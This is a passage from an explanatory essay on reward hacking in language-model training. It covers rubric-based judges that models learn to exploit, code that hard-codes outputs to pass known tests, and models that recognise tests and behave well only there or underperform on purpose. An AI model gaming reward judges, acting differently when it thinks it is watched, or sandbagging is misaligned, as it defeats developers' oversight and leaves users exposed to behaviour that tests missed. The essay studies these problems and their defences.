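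The lists are an example of an error that nobody set out to exploit. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so a designer who searched the data for signs that raters liked lists would have found none. Job applicants exaggerate traits they believe the employer wants, so a questionnaire designer can at least guess where the exaggeration will occur. By contrast, training reinforces whichever of many variations score well, including those with features that no rater, designer or user had thought about.

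The reward models probably shared these errors because they were trained on the same comparisons. On outputs unlike the training examples, they extended the same patterns in the same wrong direction, so their scores agreed and the ensemble did not reveal the errors. Coste and colleagues may have missed such errors because they measured success with another reward model, the gold model. If it also gave lists too high a score, more lists would have looked like an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this in their own checks. Reinforcement learning appeared to do less damage when they measured it with a large evaluator trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble than when they used a language model not trained on them.

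### Rubrics, combined judges and checkable answers

Many developers now replace the reward model's single number with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a question about a drug, the rubric might give three points for the correct dose and one for a warning about alcohol. An answer with only the correct dose would score 0.75. A rubric gives the designer several indicators instead of one overall impression, but a single model usually scores them all.

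Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether rubric-based rewards remain reliable when a model is trained on them. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies graded the answers with the same rubrics. Their grades did not affect the training, so they served as an audit.

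Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10 per cent. Training then favoured answers that exploited the judge's errors, even though these rates look acceptable. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

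| | Weak judge, start | Weak judge, end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical training, about two thirds of the new progress measured by the weak judge was false. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Larger language models showed the same pattern when trained with the weak judge.

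The most common error involved two-part criteria. If a rubric required an answer to tell the patient to stop taking the drug and to call a doctor, the judge might give full credit to an answer that only mentioned calling a doctor. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost identical. This similarity matters when judges are combined, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that all the judges make. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three-judge panel only to check answers. If a developer trained a model to score well with the panel, training would favour answers that all three judges wrongly accept.

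Even after training with the strong judge, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including a piece of information, so adding claims could raise the score, and the rubrics did not penalise all the ways a longer answer can be worse. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not vary the type of criteria. Teachers did something similar when they spent more time on tested topics and neglected the rest.

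Several recent papers describe how to detect or reduce the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into true quality, noise and biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, much as the model in the second section divides a questionnaire score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge grade the same answers every 20 training steps. Leniency could make the training judge's scores higher throughout, but it couldn't make them rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, so the two trends are more informative than the gap at any one time.

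*Rubric Dropout* also proposes a remedy, which is to remove some criteria at random at each step so that the model never optimizes exactly the same rubric twice. This shouldn't change the incentives much, by the argument about random weights in the second section, so any benefit would have to come from disrupting the search for narrow tricks. Removing criteria also cannot supply one that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses the problem closer to its cause by trying to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

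Developers can often train models on mathematics and programming without a judge. A program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this kind of training as highly effective. Such a reward is harder to raise by changing style alone, because a confident tone doesn't correct a wrong answer. But the reward is only as reliable as the check. Code that stores the expected outputs for ten known tests would pass those tests but fail others. For a construct such as partisan animosity or well-being, no program can look up the correct answer.

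### Tests that a model can recognize

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding models for consistent behaviour in psychological tasks, such as staying honest when uncertain or resisting pressure to conform. They claim that one advantage of their own tasks is that developers have rarely used them as training targets, but their proposal would remove this advantage. A model trained on moral dilemmas that include a user's contrary opinion might learn to resist flattery in general, or only to keep its first answer when it sees a dilemma twice.

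The difference would matter most if a model could tell a test from ordinary use. Salecha and colleagues found that some models could already do this with questionnaires in 2023, and that models that recognised the questionnaire more often also tended to shift their answers more. Disguised behavioural tests should be harder to recognise, but those built from famous experiments, with tidy scenarios and obvious temptations, may not be well disguised.

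Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request that it takes for a test, but complies with 20 per cent of the others. If it recognises nine tests in ten and mistakes one real request in ten for a test, it will comply with 2 per cent of testers' harmful requests and 18 per cent of users'. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. If training rewarded good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, it may not have taught the model to behave well elsewhere.

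Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. Recognising that a difficult mathematics problem is part of an exam doesn't help a model solve it, unless it has already seen the answer, so a high score is hard to fake, although a model can easily score low on purpose. Good behaviour is easier to fake in tests of honesty or restraint, because any model that can behave well can do so just for the test. For good behaviour in a test to be informative, the tester has to remove the clues that distinguish the test from real use, for example by taking requests from actual conversations and mixing them with ordinary work.
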